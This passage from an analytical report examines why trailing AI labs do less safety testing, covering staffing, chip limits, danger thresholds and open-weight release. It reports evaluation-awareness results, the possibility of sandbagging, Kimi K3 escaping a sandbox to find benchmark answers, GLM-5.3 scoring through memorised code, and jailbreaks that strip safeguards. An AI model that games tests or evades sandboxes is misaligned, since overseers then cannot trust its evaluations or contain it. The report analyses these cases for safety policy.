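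At 3.4 per cent, a company of 200 would have seven people for all its safety work, less than half the number needed for testing alone in the invented example. This is the best support for the idea that fixed costs squeeze small labs, but it is weak, because Olson did not disclose how she counted, according to Mentat, and did not define a safety role. A count that includes people who study how to keep models under control, people who try to break safeguards, content moderators and policy staff could be several times as large as a count of evaluators. Her sample also includes only one trailing lab, so it cannot show how safety staffing changes with a lab's size or position.

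Other head counts have the same problem. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates how many people work in the field, but for some organisations the compiler guessed what fraction of the staff worked on safety. A reader objected that the analysis included Google DeepMind but left out Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

The Future of Life Institute asked companies in a survey to describe their technical safety research teams and estimate their size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving numbers, while Z.ai reported "10+" technical staff in its Safety Center. They work on immediate product safety, such as blocking prompts that trick the model and building classifiers that catch harmful requests. Z.ai also told the institute that it has a written emergency plan, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster, and that it ran a full drill within the past year. The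 size of this staff alone doesn't explain why none of their published work concerns biological weapons or loss of control.

Published research is a second way to estimate effort. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, listed the papers labs had published up to July 2025 on preventing large-scale harm from AI, and the institute's staff extended the list to May 2026.

| Lab | Safety staff | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 |
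|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 170 together with Google DeepMind | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | about 170 together with Anthropic | 40 |
| OpenAI | about 200 | 28 |
| Meta | no figure | 9 |
| Alibaba | no figure | 4 |
| Z.ai | 10 or more, on product safety | 0 |
| xAI | 2 or 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | no figure | 0 |
| Mistral | no figure | 0 |

The three leading labs wrote 114 of the 127 papers. The list counts a short note the same as a year's work, and it may have missed papers from the companies that the institute added later. Even so, fixed costs can't easily explain why four companies have no papers on the list, because two or three people can write a paper, while a full test suite needs a sizeable team.

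The share of a lab's research that concerns safety would be a fairer measure than the total, because it accounts for the lab's size. Lennart Finke tried to calculate this share in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* He collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and had an AI model sort them by title into safety, capabilities and other work. By his count, the safety share had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at Google DeepMind and fallen steadily at Anthropic. Readers pointed out that he had missed a separate Anthropic site for safety research, that Google DeepMind publishes a great deal of science unrelated to language models, and that labs keep most of their work on frontier capabilities secret. The secrecy is the most serious problem, because the share cannot be calculated without knowing the total. Finke left out the trailing labs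 because they lack tidy archives of their research, so his figures cannot measure the safety gap between them and the leaders.

### The claim about chips

Some Chinese developers blame their thin testing on a shortage of computing power. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and the effects came up repeatedly at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), written for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. Several people told Alvin Wang Graylin that the restrictions leave labs with fewer resources for testing, which makes them more likely to cut corners. They argued that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let China have more chips.

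Every safety test uses chips that could otherwise train the next model or serve customers. Engineers at the conference put Huawei's chips about two generations behind the leading international ones, and adapting models to them also takes staff time. Huawei compensates by linking thousands of chips into one system. Graylin judges this a workable way to train models but a much poorer way to cut the cost of running them, and evaluations consist almost entirely of running models. The chip shortage could therefore affect testing more than training, particularly the long hacking tests that UK AISI implicitly recommends.

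The speakers also stood to gain from the argument. The request Graylin heard most often was for Washington to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists, and Chinese contacts also wanted access to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of advanced chips. A claim that more chips would make AI safer supports both requests. Graylin does not name the people who made it, and he reports no case of a lab dropping a particular test for lack of chips.

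His other observations weaken the claim further. He says Chinese labs now manage the shortage and that it is no longer a crisis. He also found that the labs generally treat safety as a matter of complying with government rules, which they already consider burdensome. A company with that attitude would probably spend extra chips on training models and serving customers. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources make the outcome of a crowded race more dangerous, which is another reason to doubt the claim.

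A shortage of chips also cannot explain why trailing labs outside China do less safety work. The export controls do not target Mistral or xAI, yet both scored below Alibaba and Z.ai on the Future of Life Institute's index. A shortage cannot explain why a Chinese lab would skip a set of public benchmarks that costs a few thousand dollars, either. At most, the controls may account for shallow testing at Chinese labs that already want to test.

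### Rich labs and missing documents

The trailing labs' funding does not match their safety work as closely as it would if budgets were the main cause of the safety gap. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 at a valuation of about $250 billion. A few weeks later, Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, counted 27 open jobs at xAI for people to produce and label training data, about ten times the number of safety staff it reportedly had. Lack of money does not explain xAI's safety staffing or its late and missing documents.

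Alibaba is one of China's largest companies and has published four safety papers, so it employs at least a few people with relevant skills, but it published no dangerous-capability results for Qwen 3.5 Max. Meta, also rich, ran the full procedure for Muse Spark. Wealth makes thorough testing possible, but some wealthy labs choose not to do it.

The explanation fits Mistral, Z.ai and DeepSeek better, since they have much smaller businesses behind them. But even for them, it doesn't easily explain missing safety documents, which take little work to write once a lab has its results. Z.ai had already published its CyberGym score, so discussing what the score implied about the danger of hacking would have taken only a few paragraphs. Z.ai also told the institute that it has an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI controllable. It said it had not published the plan because the field is changing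 fast and much remains uncertain, and did not mention a lack of staff.

A small safety staff is a more plausible explanation for a missing safety framework than for a missing system card. A framework takes little work to write, but publishing one commits a lab to testing each new model against its thresholds, and a company with ten safety staff may prefer not to make promises it can't keep. A system card doesn't commit the lab to any future work.

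A lab can also commission work it lacks the staff to do, as DeepSeek did with Concordia AI, without first recruiting a team of biologists and security experts.

### Staff size as a choice

Managers decide how many safety staff a lab hires, and their reasons may be the causes that a staffing explanation is supposed to compete with. If they hire engineers because they are desperate to catch up, the small safety team is a mediator of race pressure, meaning a step through which the pressure works. If they hire no evaluators because they think catastrophe is a fantasy, the small team is a result of that belief. In both cases a study would find that labs with fewer safety staff test less, but this would not show that a grant for safety staff would close the gap, because managers who did not want the tests could move the money elsewhere.

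Hiring at the leading labs follows commercial priorities too. According to Denain and Hutcheson, jobs in sales and customer support for AI adoption made up 31 per cent of open positions at Anthropic and 28 per cent at OpenAI in early March 2026, while research jobs made up 12 and 7 per cent. When a company hires this way, the share of its staff working on safety falls unless managers protect it.

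Part of the shortage may nevertheless be outside managers' control. OpenAI offered $555,000 for one safety specialist and hired from its closest competitor, which suggests that few people can do such jobs. A small lab that wanted an evaluation team might find nobody to hire at a salary it could afford, and safety researchers may be even scarcer in China. One highly paid hire is weak evidence, though, and evaluating a model four months behind the frontier may not require the most sought-after people.

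### Signs of a real shortage

Unfilled jobs would be the most direct evidence. A lab that is short of evaluators can be expected to advertise for them, keep the advertisements open for months and raise the pay, while a lab that never advertises is not trying to hire. Denain and Hutcheson's method could detect this difference, but they did not count safety jobs separately. They also warn that one listing may produce ten hires or none, so a researcher would have to follow the same listings over time and compare them with the lab's other vacancies.

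If small budgets were holding trailing labs back, the labs should also do more testing when they get more money. Paul Triolo, who attended the Shanghai conference with Graylin, mentions that Z.ai has recently raised capital, and xAI now belongs to a much larger company. On this explanation, both labs' next flagship models should come with more testing, even if their leaders, business models and governments stay the same. xAI's fall from fourth to seventh place in the institute's index between winter 2025 and summer 2026 is weak evidence against this, because the model card that the institute graded dates from November 2025, before the takeover.

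A lab short of money should drop its most expensive tests first, such as controlled trials of how much a model helps people make weapons, and keep the public benchmarks that cost a few thousand dollars. Recent documents from the three leading labs partly fit this pattern. None reported such a trial on its latest flagship model, and all ran cheaper tests, although Google DeepMind also ran its manipulation study with human participants. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral published no results even from the cheaper tests. Either they ran such tests and didn't publish the results, or something other than cost stopped them.

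Finally, a lab held back by cost should accept cheap help. The Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, a shared platform with hundreds of benchmarks for open and closed models, and the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, presented a plan at the conference to add safety tests to the same process. According to Graylin and colleagues, the laboratory has no evident legal power to demand access to other companies' models before release, and it builds competing models of its own. A company may therefore have good reasons to keep an unreleased model away from it. Those reasons mostly disappear after release for labs that publish their weights. If these labs still show no interest in free or shared safety testing, their small staffs are probably not what is stopping them.

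## Models below the danger thresholds

A lab with plenty of staff and money might still skip safety tests if its managers thought the model too weak to do serious harm. Safety frameworks formalize this view by requiring strong safeguards and heavy testing only when a model reaches a capability threshold. A lab whose models are months behind can therefore do much less than the leaders without breaking its own rules.

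### What a threshold triggers

The protections required when a model reaches a danger threshold can include filters on users' requests, tighter security around the weights, and limits on who may use the model. To check whether a model has reached a threshold, a lab can start with quick tests and stop early if the model does badly, since a model that can't find a simple bug won't be able to carry out a complex attack.

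A lab's safety obligations jump when a model crosses a threshold instead of rising gradually with the model's ability. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High in hacking and biology, so it had to apply the protections for High but none of those for Critical. It would not have had to apply either set to a slightly weaker model that fell below High.

Meta's framework would also have required less of Meta if Muse Spark had not reached the "high risk" threshold. Grok 4.1's model card gives no risk level, so outsiders can't tell whether xAI thought the model had reached a threshold.

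A lab that hasn't published a safety framework has no official danger threshold for its models to fall below. Z.ai published no framework for GLM-5.2, its flagship of June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. For such a lab, the claim that its models are below the danger level can only reflect its managers' private judgment, and it doesn't explain why the lab has no framework. A lab that was sure of that judgment could publish a framework cheaply, because it wouldn't need the expensive safeguards yet, and the framework would give outsiders a reason for the limited testing.

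### When the excuse expires

Suppose all labs set a threshold at the same level of ability, and a trailing lab is six months behind the leaders. If the leaders reach the threshold in January, the trailing lab's models stay below it until July. From then on they need the testing and safeguards that the leaders' models needed in January, so being below the threshold excuses the trailing lab from that work for only six months.

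Six months is not long at the pace of recent releases. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI. At one model every two months, a lab could use a six-month lag as an excuse for about three models. The lag in hacking has also shortened. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro level with closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

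A lab can use this excuse for longer if the threshold moves. It could raise the threshold whenever its models come close, or define danger relative to what other companies have already released. Under the relative definition, a lab that stays six months behind the leaders never reaches the threshold as long as the leaders keep improving.

If a danger threshold is fixed, a trailing lab can soon lose the excuse that its models are below it. In spring 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) from start to finish by itself. Anthropic limited access to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within about five months, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which also has strong abilities of this kind, according to *GLM-5.3 and the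 spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis that Anthropic published.

Z.ai took more precautions with GLM-5.3 than with its earlier models. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai had published no framework for its previous model, but it acted as if this one had crossed a threshold. This is the best evidence that some trailing labs do less safety work because they think their models are weak, since Z.ai did more once it no longer thought so.

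### The hacking gap, model by model

Outsiders have tested trailing labs' models for hacking more often than for any other severe danger. The results for four open-weight models from 2026 show roughly where labs could no longer excuse doing less safety work by saying their models were below the danger thresholds.

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April. Neo Research, a Singapore lab that tests AI models, estimated that V4 Pro trailed Mythos in hacking by three to six months, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. DeepSeek had given a similar estimate of its own position at launch. V4 Pro is the latest DeepSeek model that CAISI has evaluated. A reader who posted the CAISI (2026) evaluation on the forum Hacker News summarized it as showing that open models are falling further behind the American frontier. UK AISI's figures show the gap narrowing, but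 they cover only hacking, and one reader's headline is weak evidence that the gap is widening.

GLM-5.2 came out in June, and SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested it on offensive hacking and dual-use biology. The Next Web reports that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and that it refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. The hacking comparison with Opus 4.7 is therefore incomplete, which makes the "few months" less certain than the difference in refusals.

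The security company Irregular ran harder tests with its CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated attacks with many stages, each building on earlier ones. GLM-5.2 solved none of them, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It often finished the reconnaissance or an early break-in but failed to build on it. Irregular placed the model's overall hacking ability in a similar range to that of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though it was less reliable. So in June, Z.ai could reasonably have believed that its model was too weak to carry out a complex attack alone.

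Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from two tests. One is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The other is ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards so that refusals would not hide what those models could do.

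| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |
| Chrome flaws, out of 41, exploited far enough to run any code on the target | 0 | 20 on average |

GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of the network attack on average. It scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, so the best open-weight model improved noticeably within a month. Because Kimi K3 completed the network attack once, the two institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone has given it initial access. Real networks are harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberate route to the target. The institutes called the results preliminary and based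 their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

The excuse that a trailing lab's models are too weak to be dangerous does not hold for GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of the 13 scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench at least once and refused none. GLM-5.2 had completed none. GLM-5.3 moved from one compromised application into internal services, found other routes through the network when it needed them, and wrote and repaired its own tools. Irregular had never recorded a stronger result for an open-weight model. It had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

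Epoch AI estimated in October, based on GLM-5.3, that open-weight models are six to seven months behind closed models in hacking. If the gap is counted from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model matched closed models from January or February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues describe the two models as more similar than that, and their employer sells competing products. But a model half a year behind can still be dangerous. In a test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users, so an attacker who can do this quickly can exploit the flaws before the update arrives.

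### The argument that similar tools are already available

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond that of the tools people already have. A lab can argue that a model dangerous in absolute terms adds little marginal risk because anyone who wanted the same help could already get it. This argument still works after the model improves past a fixed threshold, because a trailing lab can almost always point to a stronger model on the market.

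Labenz came across this reasoning in China in July. On Cognitive Revolution, he compares the younger Chinese companies with Meta when it published the weights of Llama 2 and Llama 3. As he reconstructs Meta's thinking, its models were about a year behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so people had already had a year to trick equally capable models into misbehaving, and any disaster possible at that level would probably have happened. Labenz thinks some Chinese startups see their own releases the same way. This is his interpretation and not a statement by any company, since he promised not to name the people he met. He adds that the reasoning has held up so far for Llama but may not hold now that leading American companies have begun to report serious incidents.

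Whether the argument works depends on whether a model counts as available when its safeguards stop it from helping with attacks. If the best American models count, Kimi K3 seems to add nothing, because it reaches step 17 of the simulated network attack and they complete 28.5 steps. But if safeguards keep attackers from using those models, the best open-weight alternative in June 2026 was GLM-5.2, which reached step 11, so Kimi K3 adds six steps.

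The models' safeguards differ. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits and network attacks, whereas the public versions of the American models have their safeguards switched on. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, and the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. That comparison comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude, but SaferAI's refusal results point the same way. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI summarises the point in The Next Web: "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." The security writer Saxe goes further in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, arguing that the weaker open model is the greater threat because criminals running a capable model privately could manage teams of hacking agents through a whole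 break-in.

The marginal-risk argument is stronger when the comparison is a closed model with poor safeguards. The research group FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. Irregular had rated GLM-5.2 in about the same range as Gemini 3.1 Pro for hacking ability, so someone with a working jailbreak for Gemini might have gained little from downloading GLM-5.2. But Google can still repair a jailbroken model, while nobody can recall published weights. CAISI, which tested GLM-5.2's resistance to jailbreak prompts, warned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards however robust they are.

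People in China also told Labenz that few attackers could run these models. The newest have trillions of parameters and need powerful hardware, so most people will use them through online services, which Chinese law regulates. This is a fair response to the fear that a disturbed person with a laptop will misuse a model, but it is much weaker for a criminal group or government agency that can rent the hardware.

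Every release also lowers the marginal risk of the next one. Now that GLM-5.3's weights are public, another lab that publishes an equally capable model adds little risk, and it can truthfully cite GLM-5.3 in its defence. The same argument applies to the leading labs. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that open models had come close enough to the frontier to undercut the case for restricting Mythos. A lab that publishes the strongest cooperative model available can't use this defence, however far it is behind the leaders, because the public doesn't already have an equal. Moonshot was in that position in July and Z.ai in August.

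A full account of marginal risk would also subtract what defenders gain. Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too, not just a few companies' chosen customers, according to Baptista and Chen. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach by OpenAI, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this overstates the benefit, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Nobody has measured both effects on a common scale, so a lab that claims zero marginal risk is guessing about the net effect as well as about the attackers.

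### Knowing without testing

A lab has to test even models that are below the danger thresholds, because it can't otherwise know that they are below them. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes a model that uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and gets all its gains from post-training, the further training a developer does after the main run. During that stage, Z.ai writes, "cyber capability developed faster than we expected", and GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on exploitation benchmarks. A developer that tested only new base models would have missed the change.

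A trailing lab could argue that it doesn't need elaborate tests of its own, because the leading labs have already tested models at each level of ability and published which ones reached a threshold. The trailing lab could run a few general benchmarks, find the older model that its own resembles, and adopt the leader's conclusion about that model. Measurements give this approach some support. Open-weight models trail further on hacking than on general ability, so matching models by general score should usually overestimate the follower's hacking ability, which errs on the side of caution.

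A lab's models may not stay below the thresholds. A lab that trains heavily for programming, as Z.ai did, can raise a model's hacking ability much faster than its general scores. The lag in hacking is also an average over many tests, so a model can trail on average while matching the leaders on one dangerous task. Comparing specialised scores is safer than relying on general ones, and Z.ai could do it with public benchmarks such as CyberGym, which cost far less than long tests by experts.

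Even specialised tests can overstate or understate a model's skill. Pogorelec reports that when Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, code the model had memorised contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular had seen closed models rely on memorised code too. A high score on such a test can therefore exaggerate a model's skill at finding unknown flaws. UK AISI's findings suggest that a small text budget makes scores understate a model's skill.

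Tests of how a model behaves when no one is watching are even less reliable. Neo Research put models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation, and measured how often they recognised the test and changed their responses. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 did so 60 per cent of the time, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 39 per cent and DeepSeek's V4 Pro 17 per cent, according to The Next Web. Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest rate, at nearly 80 per cent, so the problem isn't limited to trailing labs. It mainly affects tests for the risk of losing control of a model, where a good result may mean only that the model noticed the test. It matters less for hacking tests, because a model can't fake a successful break-in, although it could fail on purpose.

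The reply therefore justifies light testing of weak models, but not skipping tests altogether. It also doesn't justify saying nothing about the choice, because a lab that relied on such a comparison could explain it in one paragraph. The documents for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3 contained no such explanation.

Differences among Chinese companies also fit this explanation poorly. Labenz recounts on Cognitive Revolution that Concordia AI reviewed ten major Chinese companies and found that five had recently published a safety evaluation with a model, though not necessarily with every model. His impression was that established companies such as Alibaba, Ant Group and Tencent put more into safety than the startups. If weak models were the main reason for doing little safety work, the startups should have the weaker models. But two startups, Z.ai and Moonshot, made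 the open-weight models that did best in this summer's hacking tests.

### Recent models that the explanation still covers

For hacking, the explanation fits DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at release. Both matched closed models from several months earlier, and GLM-5.2 could not complete one of Irregular's staged attacks. The explanation fits GLM-5.2 less well in biology, where SaferAI's results put it only a few months behind GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had already judged to have reached its High threshold. DeepSeek has since updated V4 Pro, and Concordia AI assessed the updated version in November, so the April measurements may understate what the current model can do.

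Kimi K3 can break into a small company unaided but is less capable than the best American models, so whether it falls below the danger threshold depends on which of those levels the threshold is set at. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which suggests that it no longer considers its models harmless.

This explanation doesn't apply to Muse Spark or GLM-5.3. Meta found that Muse Spark met a danger threshold, and Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of what the model could do. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI found in a 17 September assessment that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. By then, anyone had been able to download it for about three weeks.

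Mistral has the strongest remaining case that it skips safety testing because its models are too weak to be dangerous. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led all open-weight models on Epoch AI's hacking index in mid-October, so any Mistral model on the index at that time was weaker. But if Mistral is six months behind Z.ai, its models will reach GLM-5.3's level around February 2027. A lab that had skipped testing only because its models were weak would by then be testing for hacking and publishing the results.

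## Open-weight business models

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which have some of the weakest safety records, publish the weights of their main models. All three scored below 1 on the Future of Life Institute's safety index. Giving models away instead of selling access to them could produce a safety gap even if the labs were in no hurry, had plenty of staff and knew that their models were dangerous. Many safeguards work only while the developer controls the computers that run the model, so a lab that plans to give up that control has less reason to build them.

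### Why trailing labs release weights

A popular model needs many chips to answer its users, and Chinese labs are short of chips. In July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had outrun its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told the magazine that a release like this unlocks computing capacity others have already paid for.

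Moonshot can still earn money from a model that anyone can download. It sells subscriptions and API access. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3's licence also requires some companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Webster (2026), a Stanford researcher who studies Chinese technology policy, writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the aim is a share of these companies' revenue.

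Open release also puts pressure on rivals' prices. Once the weights are public, any company with the hardware can sell access, so hosts compete with one another as well as with the leading labs. Chinese labs were already charging little for their own services. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that in January 2026 Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (fragments of words) against $4.81 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, although the two had the same score on Artificial Analysis's index. Luong attributes the low prices partly to Chinese customers, who are less willing to pay for software, so a wish to undercut American companies is at most part of the reason.

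Labs also release open models to attract recruits and investment. Webster argues that other Chinese startups learned from the attention DeepSeek won in January 2025 that an open release can attract both. According to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), researchers at these labs also see open release as a way to gain credibility in the global AI community. The success of open models then put pressure on companies that had stayed closed. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but in June 2025 the company released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models.

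Finally, open weights make it easier for foreign companies to trust a Chinese model, because they can run it on their own machines instead of sending their data to a server in China. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, used Kimi to help build its coding agent, and the delivery company DoorDash gives Kimi some of its simpler work, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers' open models made up 17.1 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, slightly more than American developers' 15.8 per cent, Meinhardt and colleagues report. But James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that organisations should be cautious with models whose training data and development history they cannot examine.

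These motives are stronger for a lab that is behind. Customers will pay a premium for the best model, while the maker of the fifth best has to compete on price and convenience. Consistent with this, OpenAI and Google both offer open-weight models but keep their most capable models on their own servers. Falling behind may therefore change a lab's safety work by pushing it towards releasing weights. This could happen without race incentives, since a lab that had given up on reaching the front could still publish weights to attract users and staff.

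### What release does to safety work

If someone asks a hosted model for help breaking into a company's network, the request has to get past several safeguards, all of which the lab controls. Releasing the model's weights affects each safeguard differently.

| Safety measure | While the lab hosts the model | After the lab publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Works until a user finds a jailbreak | Anyone with the hardware can train the refusals away |
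| Filters on requests and answers | The lab runs them on all use | Each host decides whether to run any |
| Monitoring and account bans | The lab can spot an attacker and cut off access | The lab sees only its own customers |
| Repair or withdrawal | The lab can change the model for everyone | Existing copies stay in use |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | The lab can test again and correct mistakes later | Only tests before release can affect the decision to release |

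Safeguards therefore benefit a lab less if it publishes its weights. Suppose a fifth of all use of a model goes through the lab's own service. A filter on that service costs as much to build as it would if the model were closed, but it covers only that fifth. Attackers can also avoid the service, so the filter probably covers an even smaller share of the misuse. Moonshot and its competitors still have some reason to build filters, because they sell access to their models and have to protect those services from abuse.

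The number of altered copies makes the problem worse. By March 2026, developers had published more than 100,000 derivatives (models made by training or altering an existing one) of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, according to Luong. Most of them probably have harmless purposes, such as improving a model's grasp of one language or profession, but no lab could check the safeguards of so many.

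Hosts are then expected to supply the missing safeguards. TechInformed reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations, before they connect an AI agent to real systems, to decide who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it. NVIDIA offers K3 on its own platform and, in its description of the model, calls repeated testing before deployment essential. It also lists the data and methods behind Moonshot's own testing as undisclosed, so a host has to test without knowing what Moonshot has already covered.

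Moonshot could in principle require filters in its agreements with hosts. But the licence conditions that TechInformed describes concern separate agreements and branding, and do not apply to companies that use the model only internally. A criminal group that runs K3 on rented hardware is its own host and has no reason to filter its requests.

Testing a model before launch can prevent more harm if its weights are public. Suppose a lab overlooks a dangerous ability, and people use it to do harm at a steady rate. If the lab hosts the model and takes a month to notice and block the misuse, a test before launch would have prevented a month of harm. If the weights are public and people keep using them for a year, the same test would have prevented a year of harm. UK AISI calls the hacking ability of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3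 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping from a test sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, to find a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot had promised to release the model's weights by 27 July, before the problem came to light. The company could change the behaviour in later models, but not in copies that people had already downloaded.

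Open-weight business models could explain why a lab doesn't test for dangerous abilities, but only if the lab will publish the weights whatever the tests show. A hosted lab that finds a dangerous ability can add more filters, while a lab committed to publishing can't use the result. Most of the harm would also fall on strangers rather than on the lab. But a lab that publishes weights can instead delay the release, remove dangerous material and retrain, or sell the model only as a hosted service. If it refuses to consider these options, the cause is its hurry or its indifference to the risk, and open weights only make the refusal more dangerous.

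Labs that release weights can get useful outside testing during a short delay before the release. The delay costs them little if customers can already pay for the model. Moonshot offered K3 through its own services for about eleven days before the weights were due. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on the seventh day, when Moonshot could still have held the weights back.

Open weights make one kind of test more expensive. Because an attacker can retrain the model, the lab has to test the version it plans to publish and also estimate what the model could do after someone has deliberately made it more dangerous.

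### Retraining gpt-oss for the worst case

OpenAI made such an estimate before it released gpt-oss, its pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. Eric Wallace and other OpenAI researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. They also trained it to stop refusing harmful requests. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating a biological threat. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text.

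The researchers then ran the retrained model through OpenAI's evaluations for severe risks. It did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below its High threshold in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but the researchers concluded that it did not substantially advance what open models could do. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to publish the weights.

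This method's main advantage is that it tests a model an attacker could have. The published version's refusal rate is weak evidence of how safe open weights are, because the refusals are easy to remove. The method's weakness is that the researchers can only estimate what attackers with similar skills and budgets could achieve in the summer of 2025. Training methods improve, and somebody who retrains gpt-oss a year later may have better tools and data, so the worst case for the same weights can get worse.

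The comparison with other open models also depends on the test. In NIST's published results for the unmodified models, gpt-oss was clearly ahead of DeepSeek's R1-0528, an open-weight model from May 2025, on the Cybench hacking challenges. Its lead was smaller on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws.

| Model | Weights | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5 | closed | 73.5% | 65.6% |
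| OpenAI gpt-oss | open | 49.5% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | open | 35.5% | 36.0% |

The 14-point lead of gpt-oss on Cybench looks like a real advance over DeepSeek's model, although other developers may have had stronger open models at the time. But gpt-oss trails GPT-5 by even more, which supports OpenAI's conclusion that the release was well behind the best closed models.

Releasing open weights can lead a lab to do more testing. OpenAI did extra testing on gpt-oss because outsiders would be able to retrain it. But OpenAI is a leading lab with a large safety staff, had a stronger closed model to compare with, and earns its money from closed models, so this case doesn't show how a company behaves when open weights are its main business.

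### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, for example, introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with much more post-training. The weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Before publishing them, the company deliberately made the model worse at hacking.

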